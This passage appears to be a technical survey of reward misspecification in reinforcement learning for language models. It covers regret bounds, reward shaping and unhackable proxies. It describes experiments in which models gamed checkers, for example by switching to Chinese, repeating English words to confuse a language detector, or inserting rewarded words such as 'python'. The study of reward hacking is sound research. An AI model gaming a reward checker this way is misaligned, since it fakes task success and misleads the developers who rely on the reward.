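Systematic rejection of correct answers also usually only delayed learning. In one extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so almost no correct answer earned a reward at first. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic. This is possible because false rejections alone never make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one that the checker accepts. But if the checker rejects every answer in some domain, the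 model gets no signal there.

When the checker systematically accepted wrong answers close to the correct result, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about update 50, and accuracy stalled. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors by allowing them on only one side of the correct result. The new checker started with a lower false-positive rate but led to worse final accuracy, probably because it taught the models to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

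Other experiments used checkers that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly, and accuracy levelled off below its usual maximum. When it was "python", the models wrote code-like text with invented outputs, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

A short calculation shows why the word matters. Let S be the set of answers that contain it, and add the same amount s to the logit of every answer in S. The true objective then changes at the rate

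dJ_T/ds = P(S) × (E[r_T | S] − J_T).

The second factor is the average true advantage of answers with the word. Egashira and colleagues measure a normalised version, called the conditional advantage. Among the three-token phrases they tested, common phrases led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear during training. The researchers trained only once per phrase, so individual results are uncertain. These checkers give a wrong answer with the phrase the same reward as a correct answer, so the phrase has no reward advantage once nearly all answers are correct. An exploit that earns more than a correct answer, as in the three-output example, keeps its reward advantage.

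### Valid step sizes and the wrong limit

A persistent bias can defeat the Robbins–Monro conditions even without noise. Jiang and Xiao (2026), in *Second-Moment Stochastic Approximation Methods*, give a one-dimensional example. In terms of maximisation, the true objective is J_T(θ) = −θ²/2, whose gradient is −θ and whose maximum is at zero. The estimate of the gradient is −θ − ε, where ε is a positive constant. The run starts at the maximum, θ₀ = 0, with step sizes of 1/(t + 2), which satisfy both conditions:

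θ_{t+1} = θ_t − (θ_t + ε)/(t + 2).

Adding ε to both sides gives

θ_{t+1} + ε = (1 − 1/(t + 2)) (θ_t + ε) = ((t + 1)/(t + 2)) (θ_t + ε).

The product of these factors over the first t updates is 1/(t + 1), so θ_t = −ε + ε/(t + 1). The first update moves the parameter halfway from zero to −ε, and after nine updates it has covered 90% of the distance. The parameter converges to −ε and never returns to the maximum.

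The biased estimate is the exact gradient of −(θ + ε)²/2, which has its maximum at θ = −ε. This function corresponds to the proxy objective, and the run converges to θ = −ε, consistent with the theorem. Adding noise with mean zero and bounded variance would not change the limit.

The condition Σ α_n² < ∞ keeps the accumulated noise finite, but a constant gradient error ε adds up to ε Σ α_n, which is infinite under the condition Σ α_n = ∞. An infinite sum of step sizes lets a run reach a distant optimum, but it also lets a bias move the run away from one.

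### Convergence to a neighbourhood

If the bias is small, the run should end near a stationary point of J_T. Tadić and Doucet (2017), in *Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search*, prove a version of this for objectives with many peaks and saddle points. They split the error in the gradient estimate into a bias that remains bounded and noise whose weighted sums over late stretches of the run tend to zero. Their result requires step sizes that tend to zero and have an infinite sum.

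Let B be the limit superior of the bias's length, meaning the smallest level that the bias eventually stays below, apart from arbitrarily small excesses. Suppose the objective is real-analytic and the parameters eventually stay in a closed, bounded region. Stated for the maximisation of J_T, the theorem says that, with probability one,

lim sup ‖∇J_T(θ_n)‖ ≤ C B^(1/2),

lim sup dist(J_T(θ_n), stationary values) ≤ C B,

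lim sup dist(θ_n, stationary points) ≤ C B^r.

A stationary value is the value of J_T at a stationary point. The constant C and the exponent r, which lies between 0 and 1, depend on the objective and the region but not on B. When B is zero, convergence is exact. The bound on the gradient scales with the square root of the bias, so making the bias a hundred times smaller improves the bound only tenfold. The square root arises because the objective can fluctuate only by an amount of order B late in the run, while a gradient of length g, if much larger than the bias, changes the objective by an amount of order g² before it can shrink.

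A fixed reward error allows a sharper conclusion because b(θ) is then the gradient of E[δ]. The classical theorem applies to J_P and shows that ∇J_P tends to zero. Since ∇J_T = ∇J_P − b, the norm of the true gradient approaches the norm of the bias, with no square root or unknown constant. Tadić and Doucet's theorem is more useful when the bias is not the gradient of any function, which can happen when the samples come from old policies.

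Both conclusions are of little use for a softmax policy that becomes deterministic. Its logits leave every bounded region, so Tadić and Doucet's theorem does not apply. The sharper result does apply, but a bad policy can also have a small true gradient. In the three-output example, when the policy is close to the exploit, ∇J_T is close to zero and the true objective is near −1, its lowest possible value.

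### The constant-step bound with a bias term

The bound for finite runs with a constant step size η can also include the bias. The derivation again starts from the Lipschitz condition on the gradient of the true objective. With an expected update of η(∇J_T + b), the average gain in J_T is at least

η ∇J_T·(∇J_T + b) − (L/2)η²(‖∇J_T + b‖² + σ²).

The inner product equals ½(‖∇J_T‖² + ‖∇J_T + b‖² − ‖b‖²). If η is at most 1/L, the positive term with ‖∇J_T + b‖² is at least as large as the negative one, which leaves a gain of at least

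(η/2)(‖∇J_T‖² − ‖b‖²) − (L/2)η²σ².

If ‖b‖ is at most B throughout, adding these inequalities over T updates gives

(1/T) Σ E‖∇J_T(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2(J_T* − J_T(θ_0))/(ηT) + B² + ηLσ²,

where J_T* is the highest value of J_T. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, state this bound for a method that mixes two gradient estimates, one with less noise and the other potentially with less bias. They adapted it from earlier work on biased gradient methods.

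The new term, B², does not shrink with a longer run or a smaller step size.

The bound is uninformative once B² is at least as large as every possible value of ‖∇J_T‖², because every sequence of policies then satisfies it. This happens in the three-output example. The components of ∇J_T sum to zero, and their absolute values sum to at most 1 because the true rewards span a range of 2, so ‖∇J_T‖² is at most 0.5. But ‖b‖² is 0.605 when the policy divides its probability equally between the correct answer and the exploit, so B² must be at least 0.605 for B to bound ‖b‖ for all policies.

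A condition on individual updates is more informative. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

∇J_T·∇J_P ≥ ‖∇J_T‖ (‖∇J_T‖ − ‖b‖).

If the bias is shorter than the true gradient, a sufficiently small step along the proxy gradient raises the true objective. For the checker with constant error rates, the ratio of the two lengths is ρ₀ + ρ₁, so the condition is again ρ₀ + ρ₁ < 1. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since multiplying a perfect reward by six makes the bias five times as long as the true gradient without changing the gradient's direction. The cosine of the angle between ∇J_P and ∇J_T avoids this problem because it does not depend on the scale of either reward.

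### Bounding the bias by the spread of the reward error

Developers cannot compute b(θ) without the true reward, but they can relate it to errors that they might measure on a sample of outputs. Write s = ∇log π_θ(y | x) for the score function and δ̄(x) for the average reward error on prompt x under the current policy. The score function averages to zero for each prompt, so subtracting δ̄(x) leaves the bias unchanged:

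b = E[(δ − δ̄) s].

The length of an average is at most the average length, and Cauchy–Schwarz then separates the two factors:

‖b‖ ≤ E[ |δ − δ̄| ‖s‖ ] ≤ √E[(δ − δ̄)²] × √E‖s‖² ≤ G × SD(δ).

Here G² is an upper bound on the mean squared norm of the score function s, and SD(δ) is the standard deviation of the reward error across answers to the same prompt. With a separate logit for each output, E‖s‖² is 1 minus the sum of the squared output probabilities, so G = 1 always works. In a language model, E‖s‖² is the sum of the corresponding per-token quantities, so G tends to grow with answer length.

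Both averages are over the current policy. Suppose developers measured the reward error on answers from an earlier policy π_old and found that its variance was V. Reweighting those answers shows that the variance under the current policy π can be as large as

V × max over y of π(y)/π_old(y).

If an answer's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.5, this factor is at least 50. Low error on old data therefore does not ensure a small bias later in training. To guarantee a small bias for all policies, the reward error would have to be nearly the same for every possible answer to a prompt, including answers the model has never produced.

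### Gradient alignment in the three-output example

At the initial probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 for the weak answer, the correct answer and the exploit, the three gradients are

∇J_T = (−0.2280, 0.2418, −0.0138),

∇J_P = (−0.1932, 0.1864, 0.0068),

b = (0.0348, −0.0554, 0.0206).

The bias is about 0.21 times as long as the true gradient, and the cosine between the true and proxy gradients is about 0.997. But the true gradient lowers the exploit's logit, while the proxy gradient raises it. This barely affects the cosine because the exploit has a probability of only 1%, which makes its components in both gradients tiny.

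The table compares this policy with three others. A probability of zero represents the limit in which the policy no longer produces the weak answer. The last column gives the share of pairs of different outputs sampled from the policy that the proxy and the true reward rank in the same order.

| Weak, correct, exploit | SD(δ) | ‖b‖ / ‖∇J_T‖ | Cosine | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
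| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.997 | 96% |
| 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 64% |
| 0, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.66 | 1.1 | −1 | 0% |
| 0, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.1 | −1 | 0% |

While the weak answer is common, most of the gradient comes from comparing it with the correct answer, which both the proxy and the true reward score higher. Once the weak answer is gone, the only comparison left is between the correct answer and the exploit, and the proxy scores the exploit higher. So although the proxy would have ranked 96% of pairs correctly in a test on the initial policy's outputs, it ranks every remaining pair incorrectly.

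The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is loose at the start, where it gives 0.16 but the bias has length 0.07. It is exact, at 0.28, when the probabilities are 0, 0.9 and 0.1. The last row shows that the proxy gradient can be misaligned with the true gradient even when the bias is small. The reward error varies slightly less there than at the start, and the bias is less than half as long, but the true gradient has shrunk even more, so the proxy gradient still points in exactly the opposite direction.

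At the policy in the third row, the true gradient is (0, 0.18, −0.18) and the proxy gradient is (0, −0.018, 0.018). With a step size of 0.1, an exact update on the proxy raises J_P by about 0.000065 and lowers J_T by about 0.00065. Halving the step size halves both changes, so J_T still falls by ten times as much as J_P rises.

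## When the proxy's best policy is good by the true reward

Suppose training reaches a policy π_P that maximises the proxy objective, and let π_T be a policy that maximises the true objective J_T. The regret of π_P is J_T(π_T) − J_T(π_P), the true reward lost by optimising the proxy.

Write D(π) for the average reward error under a policy π, so that J_T = J_P − D. Substituting this into the regret gives

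J_T(π_T) − J_T(π_P) = [D(π_P) − D(π_T)] − [J_P(π_P) − J_P(π_T)].

The first bracket is how much the proxy overestimates its own best policy, π_P, relative to the truly best policy. The second is how much higher π_P scores than the truly best policy on the proxy objective. This difference is never negative, because π_P maximizes that objective.

In the three-output example, π_P always gives the exploit and π_T always gives the correct answer. The reward errors are 2 and −0.2, so the first bracket is 2.2. The proxy objectives are 1 and 0.8, so the second bracket is 0.2. The regret is their difference, 2, which is the full range of the true reward.

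### A bound from uniform accuracy

If the reward error of every output lies between −ε and ε, the first bracket is at most 2ε. Since the second bracket cannot be negative, the regret is also at most 2ε. If training stops h below the highest proxy objective, the regret is at most 2ε + h by the same argument.

The factor of two is necessary. If two outputs have true rewards of ε and −ε and the proxy scores both as zero, each error has size ε, but an optimiser that picks the second output loses 2ε of true reward.

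The bound gets worse for tasks that give a reward at every step. If a discount factor γ weights the reward at step t by γᵗ, per-step errors of ε can add up to ε/(1 − γ). The regret bound is twice that, or 200ε for γ = 0.99.

In the three-output example, ε is 2 and the bound is 4, which is uninformative because the true reward's range is only 2. A slightly tighter bound is the largest error minus the smallest, here 2.2, since an error shared by all outputs to a prompt cannot change which one scores highest. Even so, most errors don't matter, and underrating a bad output does no harm. An inferior output overtakes the best one only if the proxy overrates it, relative to the best one, by at least the true difference between them.

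Developers can seldom establish uniform accuracy because it concerns every output the model could produce. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens, and a reward model is trained on comparisons of only a tiny sample of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists generalisation from such limited and possibly biased data among the open statistical problems. Tests can also miss rare outputs. An output with a one-in-a-million probability has only an even chance of appearing in a test of about 690,000 samples, and later training may make it common.

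*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) considers the analogous problem for learned simulators, where the reward is known but the model of the environment contains errors. The goal is a simulator that gives nearly the right value to every policy of interest. For rewards on single outputs, requiring this of all policies is the same as requiring uniform accuracy, because some policy always produces the output with the largest error. The paper rejects a much weaker requirement, that the best achievable value be right, because two environments can agree on that value and have entirely different good policies. The three-output example shows how weak this requirement is, since the highest proxy objective and the highest true objective are both 1.

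### Changes of reward that are safe

Some proxies are good no matter how large their errors are. If r_P = c·r_T + k with c > 0, then J_P = c·J_T + k, and the two objectives rank all policies identically. The constant k may differ between prompts, since the policy does not affect which prompts it receives. One example is a checker with constant false-positive and false-negative rates that sum to less than 1.

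If the factor c varies between prompts, the best policy stays the same only when a single policy can be best on every prompt. Otherwise, the varying factor changes how the policy should trade off one prompt against another, as GRPO's normalisation does.

Tasks with successive decisions allow another safe change, called potential-based shaping. A state describes the situation at one moment; for a language model it is the prompt and the text so far. The developer chooses a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds

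γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. Over T steps the discounted additions telescope:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

If Φ is zero in every final state, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s_0), whatever the policy does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, including which one is best, because it shifts every policy's value by the same amount.

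Suppose a developer rewards progress within a mathematical solution by adding the change in Φ to the reward at each step, without discounting. Φ is the estimated chance that the text so far will lead to a correct answer, and it is set to zero when the solution ends. In one solution, Φ starts at 0.3 at the prompt, rises to 0.6, and slips to 0.5 before the end. The additions are 0.3, −0.1 and −0.5, which sum to −0.3. In another, Φ goes from 0.3 to 0.9 before the end, and the additions of 0.6 and −0.9 also sum to −0.3. Because the totals are equal, the additions give the model earlier feedback but no incentive to change its final answer.

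The rule about final states matters because, if the developer left Φ at its estimated value when the text ended, the second solution would keep a bonus of 0.6. The policy could then earn more by producing text that the estimator rated highly, whether or not it was correct. Rewarding each improvement without penalizing setbacks would also be a mistake, since a model could collect rewards by repeatedly spoiling and repairing its work. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that are not potential-based.

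*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that shaping rewards can be positive at every step of a loop and still be safe. Let Φ be 0 in final states and −1 in all others, and let γ be 0.9. Each step between nonfinal states earns a shaping reward of 0.1, so looping forever earns a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Going straight to a final state also earns a shaping reward of 1, in one step.

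Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) states it, if an added reward is not potential-based, there is some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the addition is optimal without it. Such an addition can still be harmless in a particular task.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all changes to the reward that preserve the set of optimal policies for a known task. When the task is to give a single output, the same outputs must keep the highest reward, and all other outputs may have any lower reward.

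### Keeping the best policy without keeping the order

Lowering the exploit's proxy reward from 1 to 0.79 fixes the three-output example by this criterion, because the correct answer's proxy reward is 0.8. Optimising the new proxy exactly gives zero regret. But a policy that always gives the exploit has a proxy objective only 0.01 below the maximum, and its true objective is still −1. A developer who accepted any policy within 0.02 of the maximum could end up with the one that is worst by the true reward.

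Training would also take a long time to separate the two outputs. If the policy starts with its probability split equally between them and never gives the weak answer, the exact gradient path needs a total step length of about 660 to bring the correct answer to 90%. If their scores differed by 1, it would need about 6.6.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues suggest preserving the order of all policies for a similar reason: practical algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best one.

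Preserving the order of policies requires more than preserving the order of outputs. Suppose three outputs have true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1, and the proxy squares them to 0, 0.36 and 1. The outputs keep their order, and the best policy is unchanged. But always giving the middle output earns a true reward of 0.6, while choosing equally between the other two earns 0.5 on average. Under the proxy, the values are 0.36 and 0.5, so the order of these two policies reverses.

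*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that an addition to the reward keeps the optimal policies for every original reward if and only if it keeps the order of all policies for every original reward. The proof starts from an original reward of zero, under which every policy is optimal. The addition must leave them all optimal, so it must add the same amount to every policy's value. It therefore cannot change the order of the policies under any other reward.

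Checking that a method preserves the optimal policy can be difficult. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method for converting other shaping rewards into potential-based form that was later found to alter the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues discovered the problem and proposed reducing the shaping reward during training so that it no longer affects the final policy.

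### Unhackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving the proxy can never make the true objective worse. They call a pair of rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ with

J_P(π) < J_P(π′) and J_T(π) > J_T(π′).

A proxy and a true reward are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders, though one may tie policies that the other separates. This definition doesn't depend on how training proceeds, so an unhackable proxy reward would be safe to increase by any method, for any length of time.

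On the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward gives all policies the same value or both rank all policies identically. To prove this for a single prompt, suppose a pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy π⁺ maximises both objectives, and some policy π⁻ minimises both. Let π_λ follow π⁺ with probability λ and π⁻ otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, each objective rises linearly from its minimum to its maximum.

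For any policy π, exactly one mixture π_α has the same true objective as π, and exactly one mixture π_β has the same proxy objective. If α were smaller than β, the mixture halfway between them would have a higher true objective than π and a lower proxy objective, which would make the pair hackable. If α were larger, both inequalities would flip and the pair would still be hackable. So α equals β for every policy. Since both objectives are linear in α, J_P = c·J_T + k for some c > 0. For a single prompt, the only nonconstant unhackable proxies are therefore positive affine transformations of the true reward.

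The argument needs an extra step when policies make successive decisions without remembering earlier ones. In Skalse and colleagues' example of a hallway, choosing once at the start to go always left or always right is different from choosing afresh at every step, so a mixture of two memoryless policies may not be memoryless. They therefore work with visit counts, the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state. Both objectives are linear in these counts, and the same conclusion follows for any set of policies with volume, meaning that the set contains some policy and every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. The conclusion still holds after ruling out bad or very random policies, because the policies within any fixed distance of the optimum have volume, and so do those that are nearly deterministic.

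The three-output example shows how strict this is. Suppose we correct the exploit's proxy reward to −1, so that the only remaining error is that the correct answer scores 0.8 instead of 1. The proxy now ranks all three outputs correctly, but the pair is still hackable. A policy that gives the correct answer 53% of the time and the exploit 47% of the time has a true objective of 0.06 and a proxy objective of −0.046. Always giving the weak answer scores zero on both, so switching to it from the first policy improves the proxy and lowers the true objective. Even so, a run that reaches the proxy's optimum would always give the correct answer.

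For a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, unless all policies in the set have the same visit counts. To find one, Skalse and colleagues change the true reward continuously towards a reward that ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order. Two policies must tie before their order can reverse, so stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that ties some policies that the true reward ranks differently but reverses no pair. They also show that the path can avoid rewards that tie all policies.

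Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because the one ignored room can never outweigh a difference in the number of counted rooms that are clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts all three rooms equally can also be unhackable when their values differ, but only if the differences are small enough. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, this proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

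This exception doesn't cover policy-gradient training, which passes through stochastic policies. Suppose the proxy in the three-output example scores the correct answer 1 and the other two 0. The proxy then doesn't reverse the true order of any two deterministic policies. But a policy that gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the exploit 60% of the time has a proxy objective of 0.4 and a true objective of −0.2. Always giving the weak answer scores 0 on both, so the mixed policy is better by the proxy but worse by the true reward.

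The set of softmax policies with separate logits has volume, so the negative theorem applies to it. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible outputs, and the policies it can represent form a surface without volume. For infinite policy sets without volume, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows a useful unhackable proxy and one that does not, so their results do not settle whether an actual network allows one.

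A less strict definition considers only the proxy's best policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it correlates with the true reward under a reference policy but its best policy has a lower true objective than that reference policy. With the initial policy as the reference, the original three-output proxy is hackable because its best policy has a true objective of −1, compared with 0.38 for the initial policy, while the corrected proxy, which gives the exploit a reward of −1, is not hackable. This definition is closer to what a developer worries about, but it guarantees nothing about a run that stops before the optimum.

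### Small average error and large regret

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its average error on a sample of outputs. In the three-output example, the mean absolute error under the initial policy is

0.39 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.098,

about 5% of the range of the true reward. The regret of the proxy's best policy is 100% of that range. Fluri and colleagues study this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* and call it an error–regret mismatch: a small expected error on a data distribution is compatible with large regret.

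Most of the mean error comes from underrating the correct answer, which does not cause the regret. This underrating accounts for 0.078 of the 0.098, and the exploit for only 0.02. If the developers raised the correct answer's score from 0.8 to 0.99, the mean error would fall by three quarters, to 0.024, but the regret would still be 2.

A general bound shows what the average can guarantee. Let q be the data distribution, e the mean absolute error under it, y_P the output that the proxy scores highest, and y_T the best output by the true reward. The regret is at most |δ(y_P)| + |δ(y_T)|. If these are different outputs, they contribute q(y_P)|δ(y_P)| + q(y_T)|δ(y_T)| to the mean error, which cannot exceed e, so

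regret ≤ e / min(q(y_P), q(y_T)).

For a fixed data distribution that covers every output, a sufficiently small error therefore guarantees a small regret. But the required accuracy depends on the rarest output that the proxy might select. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the mean error must be at most 0.001 if the data distribution gives that output a probability of 0.01, and at most 0.0000001 if the probability is one in a million.

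Conversely, no positive level of average error is safe for all data distributions. Suppose the proxy scores the weak and correct answers exactly but gives the exploit 1.01, and the exploit has probability p in the data. The mean error is then 2.01p, which can be made arbitrarily small by reducing p. The exploit still has the highest proxy score, so the regret is still 2.

Dann and colleagues describe the same failure in simulators. A simulator may be 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition that the trained policy learns to visit repeatedly. They propose choosing the simulator that minimises the largest value error over all policies. To find a policy that exposes such an error, they train one whose reward is the simulator's estimated error at each step. In continuous-control experiments, this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter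 for the policy. Applying the idea to a reward model would require a way to measure its errors on newly found outputs, which developers lack when they use a proxy.

### Features the proxy omits

A proxy may also measure some things correctly and omit others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, optimising such a proxy can lead to arbitrarily low true utility. The paper describes the world by a list of attributes, and a person's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute. A constraint, also continuous and increasing in every attribute, limits which combinations are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy increases with the attributes it includes and ignores at least one. An optimiser changes the world gradually, always within the constraint, and eventually brings the proxy arbitrarily close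 to its highest possible value.

If the process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum, because otherwise the optimiser could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy rewards. This is not necessarily bad, since the minimum might be acceptable.

The stronger theorem assumes that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. This means a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any proxy of this kind and any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually pushes utility down to that level if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The assumption is also necessary, because without it the conclusion fails for some incomplete proxy.

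A case with two attributes shows what the minimum does. Let the constraint be s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0 and the utility

U = −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂),

so that each further unit of an attribute is worth less than the last. The best state is (0, 0), with a utility of −2. A proxy that rewards only s₁ drives s₂ to its minimum. If that minimum is −1, the utility falls to about −3.1. If it is −5, the utility falls to about −148. The loss has no limit as the minimum falls.

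Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a recommendation system whose utility depends on four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Optimising any two of them eventually lowers total utility, because attention given to the measured pair is taken from the other two. If the optimiser could hold the omitted attributes constant, raising a suitably chosen proxy would raise utility by the same amount, so the omission is harmful only because the optimiser trades the omitted attributes for the measured ones.

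These assumptions fit some features of language-model outputs better than others. Covering more points may make an answer less concise, but getting the arithmetic right need not make the wording less clear. A true reward with a fixed range also cannot fall without limit. In the access-control experiment of Arunkumar and colleagues, where the proxy ignored irrelevant citations, the model padded its explanations but the true objective fell by less than a tenth, so the theorem explains the direction of such a change better than its size.

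### Experiments and average cases

In an early systematic experiment, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found both outcomes. They built nine misspecified proxies in four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose management and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained networks whose parameter counts varied by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment, and scored the policies on the true reward. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents had lower true reward. In four of those five, the decline came with an abrupt change in behaviour as the networks grew.

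One traffic proxy replaced average commute time with average velocity. Small networks merged their cars onto the highway, but larger ones stopped them on the ramp. This kept the much more numerous highway cars moving quickly but left the ramp passengers stuck. In Riverraid, by contrast, a proxy that penalised shooting and rewarded survival did no harm, because larger networks shot less but flew further, which also raised their game score.

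The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of these environments, including some where the true reward fell. The three-output example has the same property, with a correlation of 0.90 under the initial policy. Pan and colleagues designed the nine proxies themselves and used small networks, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real training goes wrong. The result does show that optimising a misspecified proxy harder does not always reduce the true reward.

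Skalse and colleagues similarly concede that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts any pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, even if the reversal is harmless. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would rank a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty too low, but the robot is very unlikely to find such a policy. They suggest weighting reversals by how likely they are to come up in training, or ignoring those that reduce the true reward only slightly.

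How good the proxy's best output is depends heavily on the pattern of errors, as an average-case calculation shows. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible outputs whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best output has an expected true reward of about 3.24. If the proxy adds independent errors from the same distribution, an output's expected true reward is half its proxy reward, and the output with the highest proxy reward has an expected true reward of about 2.29. The proxy overrates this output considerably, but it is still far better than a typical one.

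Now suppose the proxy is exact for 999 outputs and overrates one, chosen at random, by 10. The mean absolute error falls from about 0.80 to 0.01, but the overrated output almost always has the highest proxy reward. Its expected true reward is zero, so optimising the proxy gains nothing over picking an output at random. If the overrated output is a harmful exploit, the result is worse than random.

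Both calculations assume that training finds the output with the highest proxy reward, which it may not. In the Countdown-Code experiment, most of the models that went straight into reinforcement learning never learned the exploit.

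## True reward during training and the case for stopping early

Stopping a run before it reaches the policy that maximizes the proxy may give a policy that is much better by the true objective, or one that is worse. Limit theorems do not settle which, because the outcome of a finite run depends on how the true objective changes along the training path and where on that path the run stops.

### Total step length

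The total step length, the sum of all the step sizes, is the time t in the equation dθ/dt = ∇J_P(θ), which describes the averaged path. We can see how much it matters by removing the weak answer from the three-output example and starting with probability p = 0.01 on the exploit and 0.99 on the correct answer.

The proxy objective is now J_P = 0.8 + 0.2p. The exploit's advantage is 0.2(1 − p), and the correct answer's is −0.2p. Each logit moves at a rate equal to its output's probability times its advantage, so the exploit's logit rises at the rate 0.2p(1 − p) and the correct answer's falls at the same rate. The gap between them widens at 0.4p(1 − p). With two outputs, p changes at p(1 − p) times the rate of change of this gap, which gives

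dp/dt = 0.4 p²(1 − p)².

The solution is

0.4t = 1/(1 − p) − 1/p + 2 ln(p/(1 − p)) + 108.2,

where the constant makes p equal 0.01 at t = 0. At p = 0.5 the other terms on the right cancel, so the exploit reaches even odds after about 270 units of time. It needs 237 of these units to get from 1% to 10%, and then only 66 more to get from 10% to 90%.

The number of updates this takes depends on the step sizes:

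| Step size at update n | Meets both Robbins–Monro conditions | Updates until p = 0.5 | p after 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | 2,700 | 99.6% |
| n^(−0.6) | Yes | 120,000 | 1.6% |
| 1/n | Yes | 10^117 | 1.04% |
| 1/n² | No | Never | 1.01% |

The steps of 1/n² add up to only 1.64, so that run stops almost where it began. The two schedules in the middle both converge to the exploit, where the true objective is −1. But after 10,000 updates their true objectives are still 0.97 and 0.98, while the constant schedule has reached −0.99. The decaying schedules do better here only because they have made little progress on the proxy.

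Total step length is comparable between runs only if the rewards have the same scale, since doubling every reward doubles the gradient and halves the total step length needed to reach the same policy. With Adam, which rescales each update, the sum of the learning rates is a rougher guide to how far training has progressed.

These figures also leave out sampling noise, which is large in this example. Suppose each update uses one sampled output, a step size of 0.1 and no baseline. When the exploit is sampled, its logit rises by about 0.2 relative to the correct answer's. When the correct answer is sampled, the exploit's relative logit falls by 0.0016. At p = 0.01, these changes nearly cancel on average, so the exploit's mean net gain over 1,000 updates is only 0.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. A single run may therefore take far more or far fewer than 2,700 updates. Subtracting the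 exact J_P as a baseline reduces the standard deviation to about 0.12.

### A rise followed by a fall

In the restarted example, the true objective falls from the first update. It behaves differently when training begins at the original starting point, where the weak answer is still common. The table follows the exact proxy gradient from that original point.

| Total step length | Correct answer | Exploit | J_P | J_T |
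|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.010 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.006 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 2,400 | 0.999 | 0.0008 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| 7,180 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 7,240 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 7,300 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.90 |

While the weak answer is common, the correct answer scores above average and its logit rises quickly. The exploit has a larger advantage, but its logit hardly moves because the gradient multiplies that advantage by the exploit's probability, which is about 1%. That probability falls to 0.08% and recovers only once the weak answer is almost gone, so the exploit needs about 7,200 units to take over here instead of 270.

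This rise and fall is called a Goodhart curve, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the example, the peak is very flat and the final fall is very steep. With a step size of 0.1, the true objective would stay above 0.9 from about update 110 to update 71,800 and reach zero about 600 updates later.

The proxy's curve does not show that the true reward will fall. J_P stays close to 0.80 for thousands of units with a tiny gradient, so the run seems to have converged. Now suppose the third output is instead a rare excellent answer, with a true reward of 1, and the second is a mediocre one, with a true reward of 0.8. The proxy rewards are then exactly right, but J_P follows the same curve because training uses only the proxy.

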